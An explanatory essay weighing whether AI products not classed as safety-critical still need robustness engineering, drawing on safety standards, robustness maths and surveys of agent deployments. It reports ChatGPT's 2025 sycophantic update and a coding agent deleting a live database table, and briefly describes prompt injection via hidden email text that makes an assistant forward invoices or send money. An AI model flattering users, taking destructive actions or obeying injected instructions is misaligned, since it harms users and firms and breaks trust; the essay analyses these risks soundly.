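# Why AI products that are not safety-critical still need robustness engineering

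## What safety-critical means, and what robustness engineering is

Robustness engineering is the design, testing, monitoring and recovery work that keeps errors and attacks in a technical system from causing harm. Most of its methods come from industries where a failure can kill people. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) that rigorous approaches to safety mostly arose after the Second World War, when nuclear power, civil aviation, the chemical industry and the American missile programme each developed their own. Military accidents showed the need for them. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. Four of its 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational.

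Most artificial intelligence (AI) is used in lower-stakes products, such as chatbots, coding agents that write and change software, video recommenders, pricing tools and office assistants. Here, an ordinary product means an AI product that its makers and regulators do not class as safety-critical. Engineers disagree about how much robustness engineering ordinary products should get. Some of the confusion arises because "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" have similar everyday meanings but distinct technical ones.

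### Which systems count as critical

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or severe damage to property or the environment. Many people apply the term only to systems that can kill, and some engineers also use it narrowly. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), which takes self-driving cars as its example, mentions only death and serious injury in its definition. John Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) also includes significant property damage, and gives substantial economic loss as part of the term's customary meaning. Under this wider, formal definition, a control system that could burn down an empty warehouse is safety-critical even if it could never hurt anyone.

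A mission-critical system, such as a spacecraft's navigation system, is one whose failure can defeat the purpose of a project. A business-critical system, such as card payments or a bank's accounts, is one whose failure costs an organisation serious money or damages its standing. These classes overlap. In 1999 a $433 million Titan rocket put an $800 million satellite into a useless orbit. Leveson traces the loss partly to the preparation of software constants, a step that risk analysts had rated low-risk because it had caused no trouble before.

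Knight would class many systems that only carry information as safety-critical. On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service switched all at once from manual to computer-aided dispatch. The system worked at first but became practically unusable as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think that people died or were harmed because of the delays. Knight also cites the private networks that carry money between banks. But a class that broad includes most business-critical systems, so the label no longer helps anyone decide where to put more effort.

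The EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, is narrower. It does protect property, since it defines a "safety component" to include a part whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", as quoted in *AI Act Documents*. But products whose AI functions only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically face the duties for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's summary of the amendment. Many ordinary products use AI only in these ways.

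### How one standard grades software by harm

Within an industry, standards sort software more finely. IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the development and maintenance of software for medical devices, and it has three classes. To find the class, a manufacturer starts by assuming that the software will fail. The probability of failure counts as 1, a rule that manufacturers often misread, in the view of the Johner Institute, which writes on medical-device standards. The manufacturer then takes account of protections outside the software and asks what harm could still follow:

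- **Class A:** the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk that remains is acceptable.
- **Class B:** an unacceptable risk remains, and the possible harm is an injury that is not serious.
- **Class C:** an unacceptable risk remains, and the possible harm is death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent such damage.

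An infusion pump is a machine that feeds a drug into a vein. If a bug in its software could deliver a fatal dose and nothing else would prevent it, the software is class C. If a mechanical limiter is added that caps the flow, so that the worst outcome is a temporary illness, the same code drops to class B. If the limiter brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, the same code is class A.

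The scheme grades software by the injury it could cause. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) defines a hazardous situation as one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, but it defines classes B and C only by injury, so property damage has no grade of its own. The manufacturer also assumes from the start that the software will fail, so how often it fails doesn't affect its class. This works well for a pump beside a hospital bed, but less well for a product that makes minor mistakes for millions of users, where each loss is small but the total can be large.

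The IEC is revising the standard. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft would replace the three classes with two levels, the lower roughly matching class A and the upper covering B and C. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the new edition might not be published until 2029, so the three classes still apply.

### Reliability, safety and hazard

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause unplanned and unacceptable losses. Unlike reliability, which a single part can have, safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings.

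Leveson uses a pressure tank to distinguish safety from reliability. Thicker walls make a gas tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is much higher and the damage is greater. In the version in *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, the designers instead fit a relief valve that lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous. The valve prevents an explosion even if the walls stay thin and, on their own, less reliable.

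A system can also do harm when every part works as specified. Leveson's white paper describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did this when a signal reported low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added to the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, its relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air, although no component had failed. The case also shows that a relief valve reduces pressure without making what it releases any less dangerous.

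Engineers therefore try to prevent hazards. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for hazard analysis, Leveson and John Thomas define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. At a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and how near people live, which the plant's engineers don't control. By the same definition, an office assistant that reads mail from strangers and can send the company's files to any address is in a hazardous state, even if it runs for a year without incident. The worst-case condition is that a stranger works out how to exploit this access.

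### Robust against what?

Robustness is how far a system keeps working correctly when its inputs, conditions or tools differ from those its makers expected, whether by accident or by attack. For a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules, there is a formal version. Let f be the model and x an input. Choose a distance function d, which measures how far apart two inputs lie, and a limit ε (epsilon). The model is robust at x if

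for every input x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

Every input within distance ε of x must get the same output as x. For example, if the model recognises a stop sign in a photograph, it must also recognise it in every copy altered by no more than ε.

The condition applies to one input at a time. A model could satisfy it for every input only by always giving the same answer. You can turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed-limit sign through many steps, each smaller than ε. If no step may change the output, the last picture gets the same label as the first. So any useful model has some inputs, close to the boundary between two answers, where a change smaller than ε alters the output.

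The condition also tests only whether the model's answers stay the same, not whether they are correct. A model that classifies a stop sign as a billboard, and keeps doing so under every small change to the image, is robust at that input even though it is wrong. Kuwajima and colleagues address this by measuring the largest radius within which the model still gives correct answers. Checking is computationally demanding in any case. According to *Safety*, the methods that give firm guarantees often take as much computation as several thousand runs of the model for a single input.

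The formula leaves the distance d open, so a maker who calls a product robust tells the buyer very little without naming the disturbance. For road signs, the engineer may want to allow for rotation, fog, or rain on the lens, and each needs its own measure of distance. Distance is harder to define for text. "Cancel my order" and "Don't cancel my order" differ by a few letters, but a shop's chatbot must treat them differently. It should respond to "I've changed my mind, please send nothing" as it does to "Cancel my order", though the two share few words. A distance that counts changed letters would wrongly treat the first pair as similar and the second as different.

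Distribution shift, one of the three sources of disturbance that matter most in practice, is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, a shop might train a recommender on last winter's purchases and still be running it in July. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that developers usually split one body of data into a training part and a test part. These parts resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles the data in operation, so the shop's recommender can have a high test score even as its recommendations get worse.

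Infrastructure faults are failures in the equipment and services around the model, such as a worn sensor or a database that returns yesterday's figures. If a pricing tool loses its connection to the warehouse, it may read the missing stock count as zero and raise the price because the goods appear scarce, even though the model calculates correctly from that false count.

An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make a system fail. *Safety* reproduces an experiment in which small stickers, placed at chosen points on a stop sign, led a model to read it as a speed-limit sign. In prompt injection, the office equivalent, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the system treats them as commands. A message to an AI office assistant might contain, in white text on a white background, a request to forward the latest invoices. Random noise would almost never produce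 that input, but an attacker needs to find only one that works, so a good average result against noise is weak evidence that a system will withstand attacks.

### Why a model has no full specification

With conventional software, a tester can often check whether an output is right. An invoice program's specification requires the total to equal the sum of the lines, which anyone can add up. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, can in principle cover every possible invoice. Nobody can write a comparable rule for whether a review is abusive or which reply would help a customer, which is largely why developers use machine learning for such tasks.

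Leveson defines reliability by reference to requirements, so the idea is weaker when requirements are missing. If nobody has stated or assumed any, no behaviour can count as a failure. Kuwajima and colleagues find that learned models lack both requirements and a design. Developers seldom specify the conditions in which a model must work or how well it must perform. The design is missing because training sets the model's parameters, which no engineer could choose by hand.

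Their remedy is to use carefully chosen test data in place of requirements, and training data in place of a design. In their example, a driving system's test data consist of 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, with a performance target for each condition, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians on fine days. This specification is statistical, so a model can meet it in full and still mistake one pedestrian in ten for a vehicle. It also doesn't cover snow. Developers can measure how often a model errs on a sample, but they cannot check its behaviour against a complete account of what is correct.

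### The kinds of harm

A model causes harm only when a system or a person acts on its output. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as losing anything of value that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable to lose. Their examples include death, injury, property damage, loss of reputation and leaks of sensitive information. Safety engineering has long covered financial losses too. Leveson writes that engineers in the chemical industry called safety work "loss prevention", a term that came from the needs of insurance and covered plant damage, third-party claims and lost production.

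For ordinary AI products, losses of property and money include deleted or leaked data, damaged equipment, mistaken payments and the cost of repairs. Damage to reputation falls on the company that deploys the system, often with a model that another company made. Harm to individuals and society includes unfair treatment, stress and damage to mental health, and at a larger scale the poverty and polarization that *Safety* lists among possible harms. This last group is the hardest to count. If a video feed slowly makes its users more anxious, there is no date or bill to record, as there is when a coding agent deletes a database.

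## The case for keeping costly robustness work for safety-critical systems

An engineer can accept that a video feed or a pricing tool does some harm and still think it wasteful to build it to the standards of an aircraft. The most careful argument for this view comes from two papers that start from a definition of safety instead of a list of dangerous industries. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), the IBM researcher Kush Varshney split applications into two types. In Type A, which includes medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, a prediction supports a decision that can change someone's life. In Type B, such as choosing the top story on a news site, the stakes are low and the scale is large. Varshney argued that only Type A needs more than good average accuracy. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016, revised 2017), which he wrote with the engineer Homa Alemzadeh, keeps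 the argument but sorts applications into three classes.

### A definition with a threshold

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for unwanted outcomes severe enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known, as they are for a roulette wheel. Under epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown because knowledge is missing. A lender that opens in a new region faces this kind of uncertainty, because it has no record of how often people there repay. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat risk and epistemic uncertainty separately, although some decision theorists think that probabilities can express all uncertainty.

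Varshney and Alemzadeh's argument depends mostly on the threshold. An unwanted outcome below it is a matter of quality, and the maker only has to keep the expected cost down, while above it the maker must also guard against conditions that nobody has measured, which is the expensive part. Leveson's definition of a loss has no cut-off except what stakeholders find unacceptable. Varshney and Alemzadeh leave it to society to measure the costs, and they attach costs to sets of events as well as single ones, so one could reply that many small harms add up.

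### From average error to the worst case

Developers usually train a model to make its average error small. The quantity they would like to minimise is the expected risk:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Here h is the model, X an input and Y the correct answer. The loss function L puts a number on how far the prediction h(X) is from Y, and E is the average over all the cases the model could meet, weighted by how likely each is. Nobody knows those likelihoods, so developers minimise the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss over m training examples:

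R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

With enough examples, the second quantity approaches the first if there is no distribution shift. Even then, the examples may include none of the rarest kinds of cases, where the model's answers depend on assumptions built into its design.

Varshney and Alemzadeh add that a model may be used on very few cases. If a model errs 1% of the time, its error rate over a million independent uses will almost certainly fall between 0.97% and 1.03%. Over ten patients, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one gets a wrong answer, and the error rate for that group is then at least 10%. Varshney writes that the maximum error matters more than the average for a model that will serve only a handful of patients.

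Their remedy borrows the idea of a safety margin. Let θ (theta) stand for the unknown condition, and let R*(θ) be the risk of the best model anyone could have chosen had they known θ. The robust objective is to choose the h that minimises

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

In words, the developer looks for the model whose worst shortfall, across all the conditions considered, is smallest. An invented example shows what this adds. A lender to farmers must choose between two models, and the figures are bad decisions per 100 applications:

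| | Ordinary year | Drought year | Worst gap from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible model | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Model A | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Model B | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The robust objective selects model B, which makes twice as many bad decisions as model A in every ordinary year. If droughts come one year in twenty, model A makes fewer bad decisions over time, and model B does better only if droughts come more often than one year in six. Model B makes sense when the lender can't estimate how often droughts come, or could not survive a year with model A's drought losses. The method also protects only against the conditions on its list. If floods are missing, model B may do no better in a flood than model A.

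Using the robust objective lowers everyday accuracy and brings little benefit when a developer has few unknown conditions to worry about. Varshney and Alemzadeh exempt data products partly for this reason.

### Machines, decisions about people, and data products

Cyber-physical systems, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, combine computation with physical parts. They have too many possible outcomes for anyone to list, let alone to estimate the harm from each. The training data for a surgical robot often come from experienced surgeons performing elementary gestures, which don't cover what happens in a real operation. Varshney and Alemzadeh still don't want developers to put equal effort into preventing every failure. They used 14 years of adverse-event reports to the US Food and Drug Administration to find which failures of surgical robots hurt patients, so that developers could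 concentrate on those and ignore the harmless ones.

The second class is decisions about people, including parole, medical treatment and loans. Varshney and Alemzadeh count these as safety matters because a wrong decision soon does serious harm "in a human sense", even if nobody is physically injured. One of their projects concerned loans for solar panels in rural India. Using applicants' surnames made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair, because surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste. Another project predicted which IBM employees would resign. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without promotion, and the data included nobody similar for the model to learn from, so they had such cases inspected by hand.

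Data products supply information automatically, for example by placing advertisements, recommending media or filtering spam. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider the objection that an advertisement for a lower-paid job could eventually leave someone worse off, but they do not view "such a delayed and only hypothetical consequence as a safety issue". They also see little uncertainty in these products. Developers can train on billions of examples and run A/B tests, which compare results between randomly chosen groups of users given different versions. They can then easily measure average performance over millions of clicks, which is what matters for these products.

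Their exemption therefore rests on both low cost and low uncertainty. Varshney noted that there was no reason in advance to expect the two to go together, but found that they did in the applications of the time.

### The price of extra reliability

Hours that engineers spend on a music recommender are not available for an infusion pump. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its online services, argues that one further step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. The cost includes spare machines and the features that engineers don't build while they work on reliability. In Google's example, raising the share of successful requests from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth 0.09% of revenue, or $900 for a service with $1 million in revenue. If the improvement costs more than that, the company should leave the service as it is. Users may not notice the improvement,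 because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does.

The calculation works only if every request has equal value and a failed one costs no more than the revenue it would have brought in. Google does not assume this of all failures. Its chapter compares a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while fixing the second fault. So even on the economic view, faults in one product can deserve very different amounts of effort.

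Certified robustness is the clearest case of a method too expensive for most products. A certificate guarantees that a model is robust at a given input, out to a stated distance. The most widely applicable method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, the vote cannot change within a radius of

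σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and p at 84%, the radius is about 0.5. The cost arises because p has to be estimated afresh for every image.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard procedure takes up to 100,000 model runs per image. That took about 110 seconds on one graphics processor, so 50,000 images would need more than 1,500 hours. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a smaller baseline of 2,000 runs, but even then a recommender with a million requests a day would need two billion runs daily.

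The computation required is now falling. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the runs with a substitute test, which cuts the total from 2,000 runs per image to 51. The substitute certifies 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full method. Its guarantee is also weaker. On average, at most 5% of inputs will pass the test even though an attacker has changed the answer, but this limit is not guaranteed for any particular input or group of users. Park and colleagues train a second model to predict the result of the vote in one run, which saves more computation than the training uses after about 100,000 queries. A popular product passes that number quickly, so the saving is largest in the high-volume products that Varshney thought needed certificates least. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses a different method, with guarantees that are not statistical, and scales it to models with billions of parameters.

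Cost is therefore a weaker objection to certifying an image classifier than it was in 2016. For an office assistant, the main obstacle is that certificates cover only small changes. A certificate might cover a few inserted or deleted words, but a stranger who writes to the assistant can choose every word of the message.

### Who defends the view now

The legal version of this view is that rules should be graded by risk, as in the tiers of the EU's AI Act. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argued for this before New York's city council on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Tomkowitz warned that the council's bills could cover customer-service and productivity software, and asked it to confine duties to "clearly defined high-risk uses". One bill would require third-party validation before anyone could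 sell or deploy an AI system, and Tomkowitz proposed risk assessment and documentation instead. The Chamber has a financial interest in narrower rules because its members would pay for compliance. Its position concerns only legal duties, so a company can agree with it and still test its own products thoroughly.

Among developers, the closest position to this is the policy of releasing early and fixing what goes wrong, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once withheld a language model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse, and later decided that this much caution was out of proportion to the model's power. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critical commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's reasoning that the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". The company still held this view in July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an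 era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of corporate security, adds a practical argument against strictness. If the security team refuses every request to use agents, employees will connect them in secret, and nobody will be able to monitor them or switch them off. The guide recommends making the risk "legible and bounded" and then accepting it deliberately. This only partly supports Varshney's view, because somebody still has to do the robustness work that sets the bounds.

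### From a spam filter to an agent

For a spam filter in 2016, the premises mostly held. Messages caught by mistake usually went to a folder where the user could find them, and each one the user moved back gave the developers a labelled example. A user who received thousands of messages a year also saw close to the filter's average performance. The assumption of low uncertainty was the weakest, because spammers change their methods to get past the filter, but with so many messages developers would quickly see a drop in accuracy. Varshney and Alemzadeh also conceded that losing some emails does more harm than losing others.

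A small firm in 2026 might ask an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer records. If the agent deletes the wrong entries and there is no backup, the harm is immediate and certain.

The best figures on how common such actions are give the older view some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that agents took through its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. But 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, which they surely are not, a task of 50 actions would have a one-in-three chance of including at least one. Many of these irreversible actions would be harmless, such as an ordinary email to a customer. Anthropic warns, however, that the averages can hide risky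 uses. Its model Claude also classified each action in isolation, so it could have missed harm that built up over several steps.

The premise that data is plentiful has less support. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the surveyed agents, 43% served only hundreds of users. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). One team built different tools and dialogue for each client, so no standard test would fit. Another, whose agent worked on insurance approvals, learned of errors only through financial losses or delays to patients. In small samples, rare faults are easy to miss. For example, a team that tries 300 tasks has a 74% chance of never seeing a fault that affects one task in 1,000. In a survey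 of 27 AI product companies reported in *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, and 70.4% relied on developers to test as a side task.

Pan and colleagues also found that many teams deliberately kept the stakes low. Some agents could only read data, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample dates from 2025 and leans towards the researchers' professional networks, so it is better evidence of how careful teams work than of how common such care is.

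Large A/B tests also have limits, because they detect only what developers measure and can favour a harmful change if users enjoy it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

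In that case, OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback restored the old model for everyone, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Correcting the agent a week later likewise does not help the firm whose records were deleted. It also does not help the firm that the agent performs well on average across all its customers, because the firm ran the job once and bore the whole loss.

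Varshney and Alemzadeh's 2016 definition fits this agent better than their three classes do. They describe uncertainty as high when a model makes only a few predictions in conditions its training may not represent. Whether the potential harm also passes the definition's threshold depends on what the agent can do. The harm stays below the threshold if the agent only drafts bug reports for an engineer to check, but can exceed it if the same model has permission to alter a firm's only copy of its customer records. Under the definition, the agent's makers would then have to plan for conditions they haven't measured, even though regulators would probably class it as an ordinary product.

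## The case for robustness work in ordinary products

Varshney and Alemzadeh exempted spam filters and recommenders from safety engineering because they judged that the harm from these products fell below their threshold. *Safety*, the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, instead considers safety relevant to almost every system that uses machine learning. It says that developers outside the traditional safety-critical fields often pay little attention to safety and that "this is a mistake", because software that is unlikely to kill anyone can still do harm on a smaller scale. For example, a malfunctioning smart alarm can create a noise nuisance, and a video site's recommendations can cause stress.

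The chapter classes robustness under reliability and doesn't present it as the cure. Its author complains that people in industry and research often discuss robustness to the exclusion of wider safety questions. A social media feed can make its users anxious while working exactly as its makers intended, and a more robust model would not change that. The case for robustness engineering in ordinary products therefore depends on whether errors or attacks cause enough of the harm to be worth the cost of preventing them. Four separate arguments support the claim that they do, and a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

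### Small losses in large numbers

Risk managers usually rank a hazard by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by the severity of the harm. An invented example shows how a harmless-looking product can come out ahead of a dangerous one. Suppose people use an AI assistant a billion times a day, it makes a costly error once in a million uses, and each error costs somebody $20. The yearly loss is

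1,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × $20 × 365 = $7.3 million

An industrial machine that causes a $10 million accident once a decade does an average of $1 million in damage a year, and its owner would expect inspections and a formal hazard analysis. The assistant does about seven times as much damage, and it would still do more than the machine if each error cost only $3.

This result depends on the product having a billion uses. At a million uses a day, the yearly loss is $7,300, which would pay for very little engineering. The argument therefore applies to very popular products, and perhaps to less popular ones that share a model and its faults.

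Heavy use also makes some kinds of prevention expensive. An annual loss of $7.3 million, spread over 365 billion uses, is two thousandths of a cent per use. If a second model checked every answer for a hundredth of a cent, the checks would cost $36.5 million a year, five times the loss. But if engineers could find and fix the fault for $2 million, the work would pay for itself within four months. The loss is therefore a good reason to fund work whose cost doesn't grow with use, but not to run expensive checks on every request.

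When losses are all in money, the case against adding them up is fairly weak. Some people would object that a thousand people who lose $20 each are only annoyed, while the owner of a wrecked $10 million machine is in a much worse position. But if the owner has insurance, many policyholders pay for the accident through their premiums, so that loss is also divided into many small ones.

The objection is much stronger if the machine kills someone. If harms are simply added up, enough $20 losses would outweigh a death, which many people find unacceptable. One alternative is to add up only harms that are similarly serious. On that view, many lost limbs might together outweigh a death, but no number of $20 losses could. Defenders of addition reply that governments already accept such trades, for example when they decide against putting a crash barrier on every road because of the expense.

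An assistant's maker can mostly avoid this dispute, because it is deciding whether preventing the errors would cost less money than the errors do. The dispute matters more to a regulator who has a fixed number of inspectors and must choose between assistants and machines. The distribution of losses also matters. An average loss of $20 could mean that 999 people a day lose nothing and one person suffers a serious loss of $20,000.

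How bad the losses look also depends on what they are compared with. When Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one participant asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or the difference from a world without AI. The participant gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, making them less likely to receive transplants. The formula looks less harmful if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance might not cover. Similarly, if human clerks used to make twice as many $20 errors, the assistant has reduced losses overall. That is a reason to keep using it, but the remaining $7.3 million in losses is still just as worth preventing if a cheap repair exists.

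### One model in a clinic and a shop

Exempting ordinary products from robustness work requires deciding which products are ordinary, but the same model can have both ordinary and safety-critical uses. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, describes a vision model with two users. A hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and patients could come to harm if it is less accurate on darker skin. A retailer uses it to process returned goods, and could lose money if fraudsters exploit weaknesses in its image detection. Each company controls how it uses the model, but neither controlled how it was trained. The developer who trained it cannot classify it simply as safety-critical or not, because the answer depends on the use.

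The example also supports the other side. Saeri and colleagues use it to argue that companies should report on different risks depending on their sector and role. A regulator could likewise class each use separately, with strict rules for the hospital and light ones for the shop. The standard for medical software does something similar when it puts the same pump code in a lower class once a limiter caps the flow. The categories would then be stable as long as the uses stayed the same.

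The maker of an infusion pump decides what the pump can do, but the maker of a general AI assistant leaves much of that decision to customers, who may not realise they are making it. For example, a small firm might buy an assistant to summarise email, and a few months later an employee might connect it to the firm's accounting software so that it can pay invoices. The model and the supplier's documentation haven't changed, but an instruction hidden in a stranger's email could now make the assistant send money.

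The data an agent can reach matters as much as its tools. One participant in the expert study recalled an anecdote about a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database, and estimated the damage at perhaps thousands of dollars for a small company. The participant wrote that the same deletion in a national aviation authority's passenger records "would cause mayhem".

Repeating the risk assessment whenever somebody gives a system new tools, new data or a new task is cheaper than building every general-purpose model to the standard its most dangerous use requires. Under the second approach, a shop would pay for safety that only a hospital needs. Another participant held the deployer primarily responsible for matching a system to its use, but had raised the rating for developers too. This expert argued that developers need to tell deployers clearly what a model can do and make it more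 robust on the "long tail of possible inputs", so that a reasonable decision to deploy it doesn't lead to a rare failure.

### People who did not choose the product

A person who dislikes an unreliable note-taking app can stop using it. But someone who is refused a loan because a bank's software misread their payslip didn't choose the software and may not know it made a mistake. A participant in the expert study pointed out that the bank in such cases is highly vulnerable to bias in its system, and that the rejected applicant is extremely vulnerable despite not being a user.

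Saeri and colleagues asked the experts about this group, which they call affected stakeholders. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' median ratings of the group's vulnerability were 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks in the study, and their median ratings of its responsibility for dealing with those risks were mostly 2 or 3. The case for leaving robustness to the maker of an ordinary product depends on dissatisfied customers complaining or leaving. The maker hears much less from people who were never customers, and has less to lose by ignoring them.

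Still, the experts rated users as about as vulnerable as bystanders. It is also unclear how much robustness would help bystanders. A lending model could unfairly reject the same group of applicants in all conditions, even with perfect data. Better robustness would help an applicant whose payslip the software misread, but the unfairly rejected group would need a fairer rule or someone to appeal to.

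One expert participant objected to putting the main responsibility on the makers of general-purpose AI, arguing that knife makers would eventually sell only blunt knives if the law held them more responsible than users for knife crime. The comparison works for deliberate misuse, where the qualities that make a tool useful also make it dangerous. It is less convincing for malfunctions, because a loose blade doesn't make a knife more useful, and the maker can fix it without blunting the knife.

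### Rare inputs and attackers

An average score mostly reflects common cases. Suppose a shop's returns system judges 99.8% of items correctly but fails on every pair of shoes with a replaced sole, which make up 0.1% of returns. Fixing that fault would raise the score only to 99.9%. *Safety* recommends separate test sets for such corner cases, because they are too rare in an ordinary test to affect the overall result much. Developers of self-driving cars do this for sinkholes and for art made of traffic lights. The method covers only cases that somebody has thought of in advance.

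For cases that nobody has thought of, developers can only test widely, and the numbers soon become impractical. If a fault affects a share p of uses, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects a fraction p of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when n is roughly 3 ÷ p. A team would need about three million trials without a failure, all typical of real use, to be 95% confident that a fault affects less than one use in a million.

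Attackers create a different problem because they change how often the rare case occurs. A certain odd phrase might make a shop's chatbot approve any refund, but customers might type it by accident only once in a trillion messages. At a billion messages a day, the shop would expect to see it about once every three years. If somebody found the phrase and posted it online, it might arrive thousands of times in an afternoon. A risk estimate based on past traffic would be accurate only until then.

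Several participants in the expert study thought such faults were common. One blamed some form of brittleness for most performance failures in current deployments. Another worried that developers in a hurry would ignore rare conditions, and that the effects would be worst in finance. These are informed opinions, but neither expert gave figures.

Rare faults matter less when the maker can find and fix them before they do lasting damage, as with the spam filter of 2016. Attackers also need a motive. Hardly anyone gains by making an app misfile a recipe, but people can make money by fooling a system that pays refunds automatically.

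The argument is also a reason not to rely on more testing. If no practical amount of testing can find the rarest faults, some will remain in the product however long the team works on the model, so the maker has to consider how much damage a single error can do.

### Where experts rank lack of robustness

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies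 and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

One of the 24 risks was "lack of capability or robustness", which the study defines as AI systems failing to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. Of the 272 experts, 127 listed it as an area of expertise, more than for any other risk except lack of transparency and governance failure. It was not among the five risks that experts most often chose as a top concern, or among the five with the highest expected severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. With pragmatic mitigations in place, the experts on average gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and five of them more than 10%. This risk was not one of those five, so its figure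 lies between 5% and 10%.

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe and warn against reading them as calibrated frequencies. Read that way, even 5% would be alarming for a risk outside the top group, but the estimates may be too high. Experts in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The order of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages, but the scores were close together, with the top five all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

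The ranking also provides little information about ordinary products in particular. The study's definition covers failures everywhere and specifically mentions critical applications. It is also unclear how the scale treats small losses. It counts a financial loss below $10,000 as negligible and one between $1 million and $100 million as substantial, the same level as an event with 1 to 99 casualties. A single $20 error by the invented assistant would be negligible, but a year of them would be substantial, so an expert's answer could move by two levels depending on whether they thought of single incidents or yearly totals.

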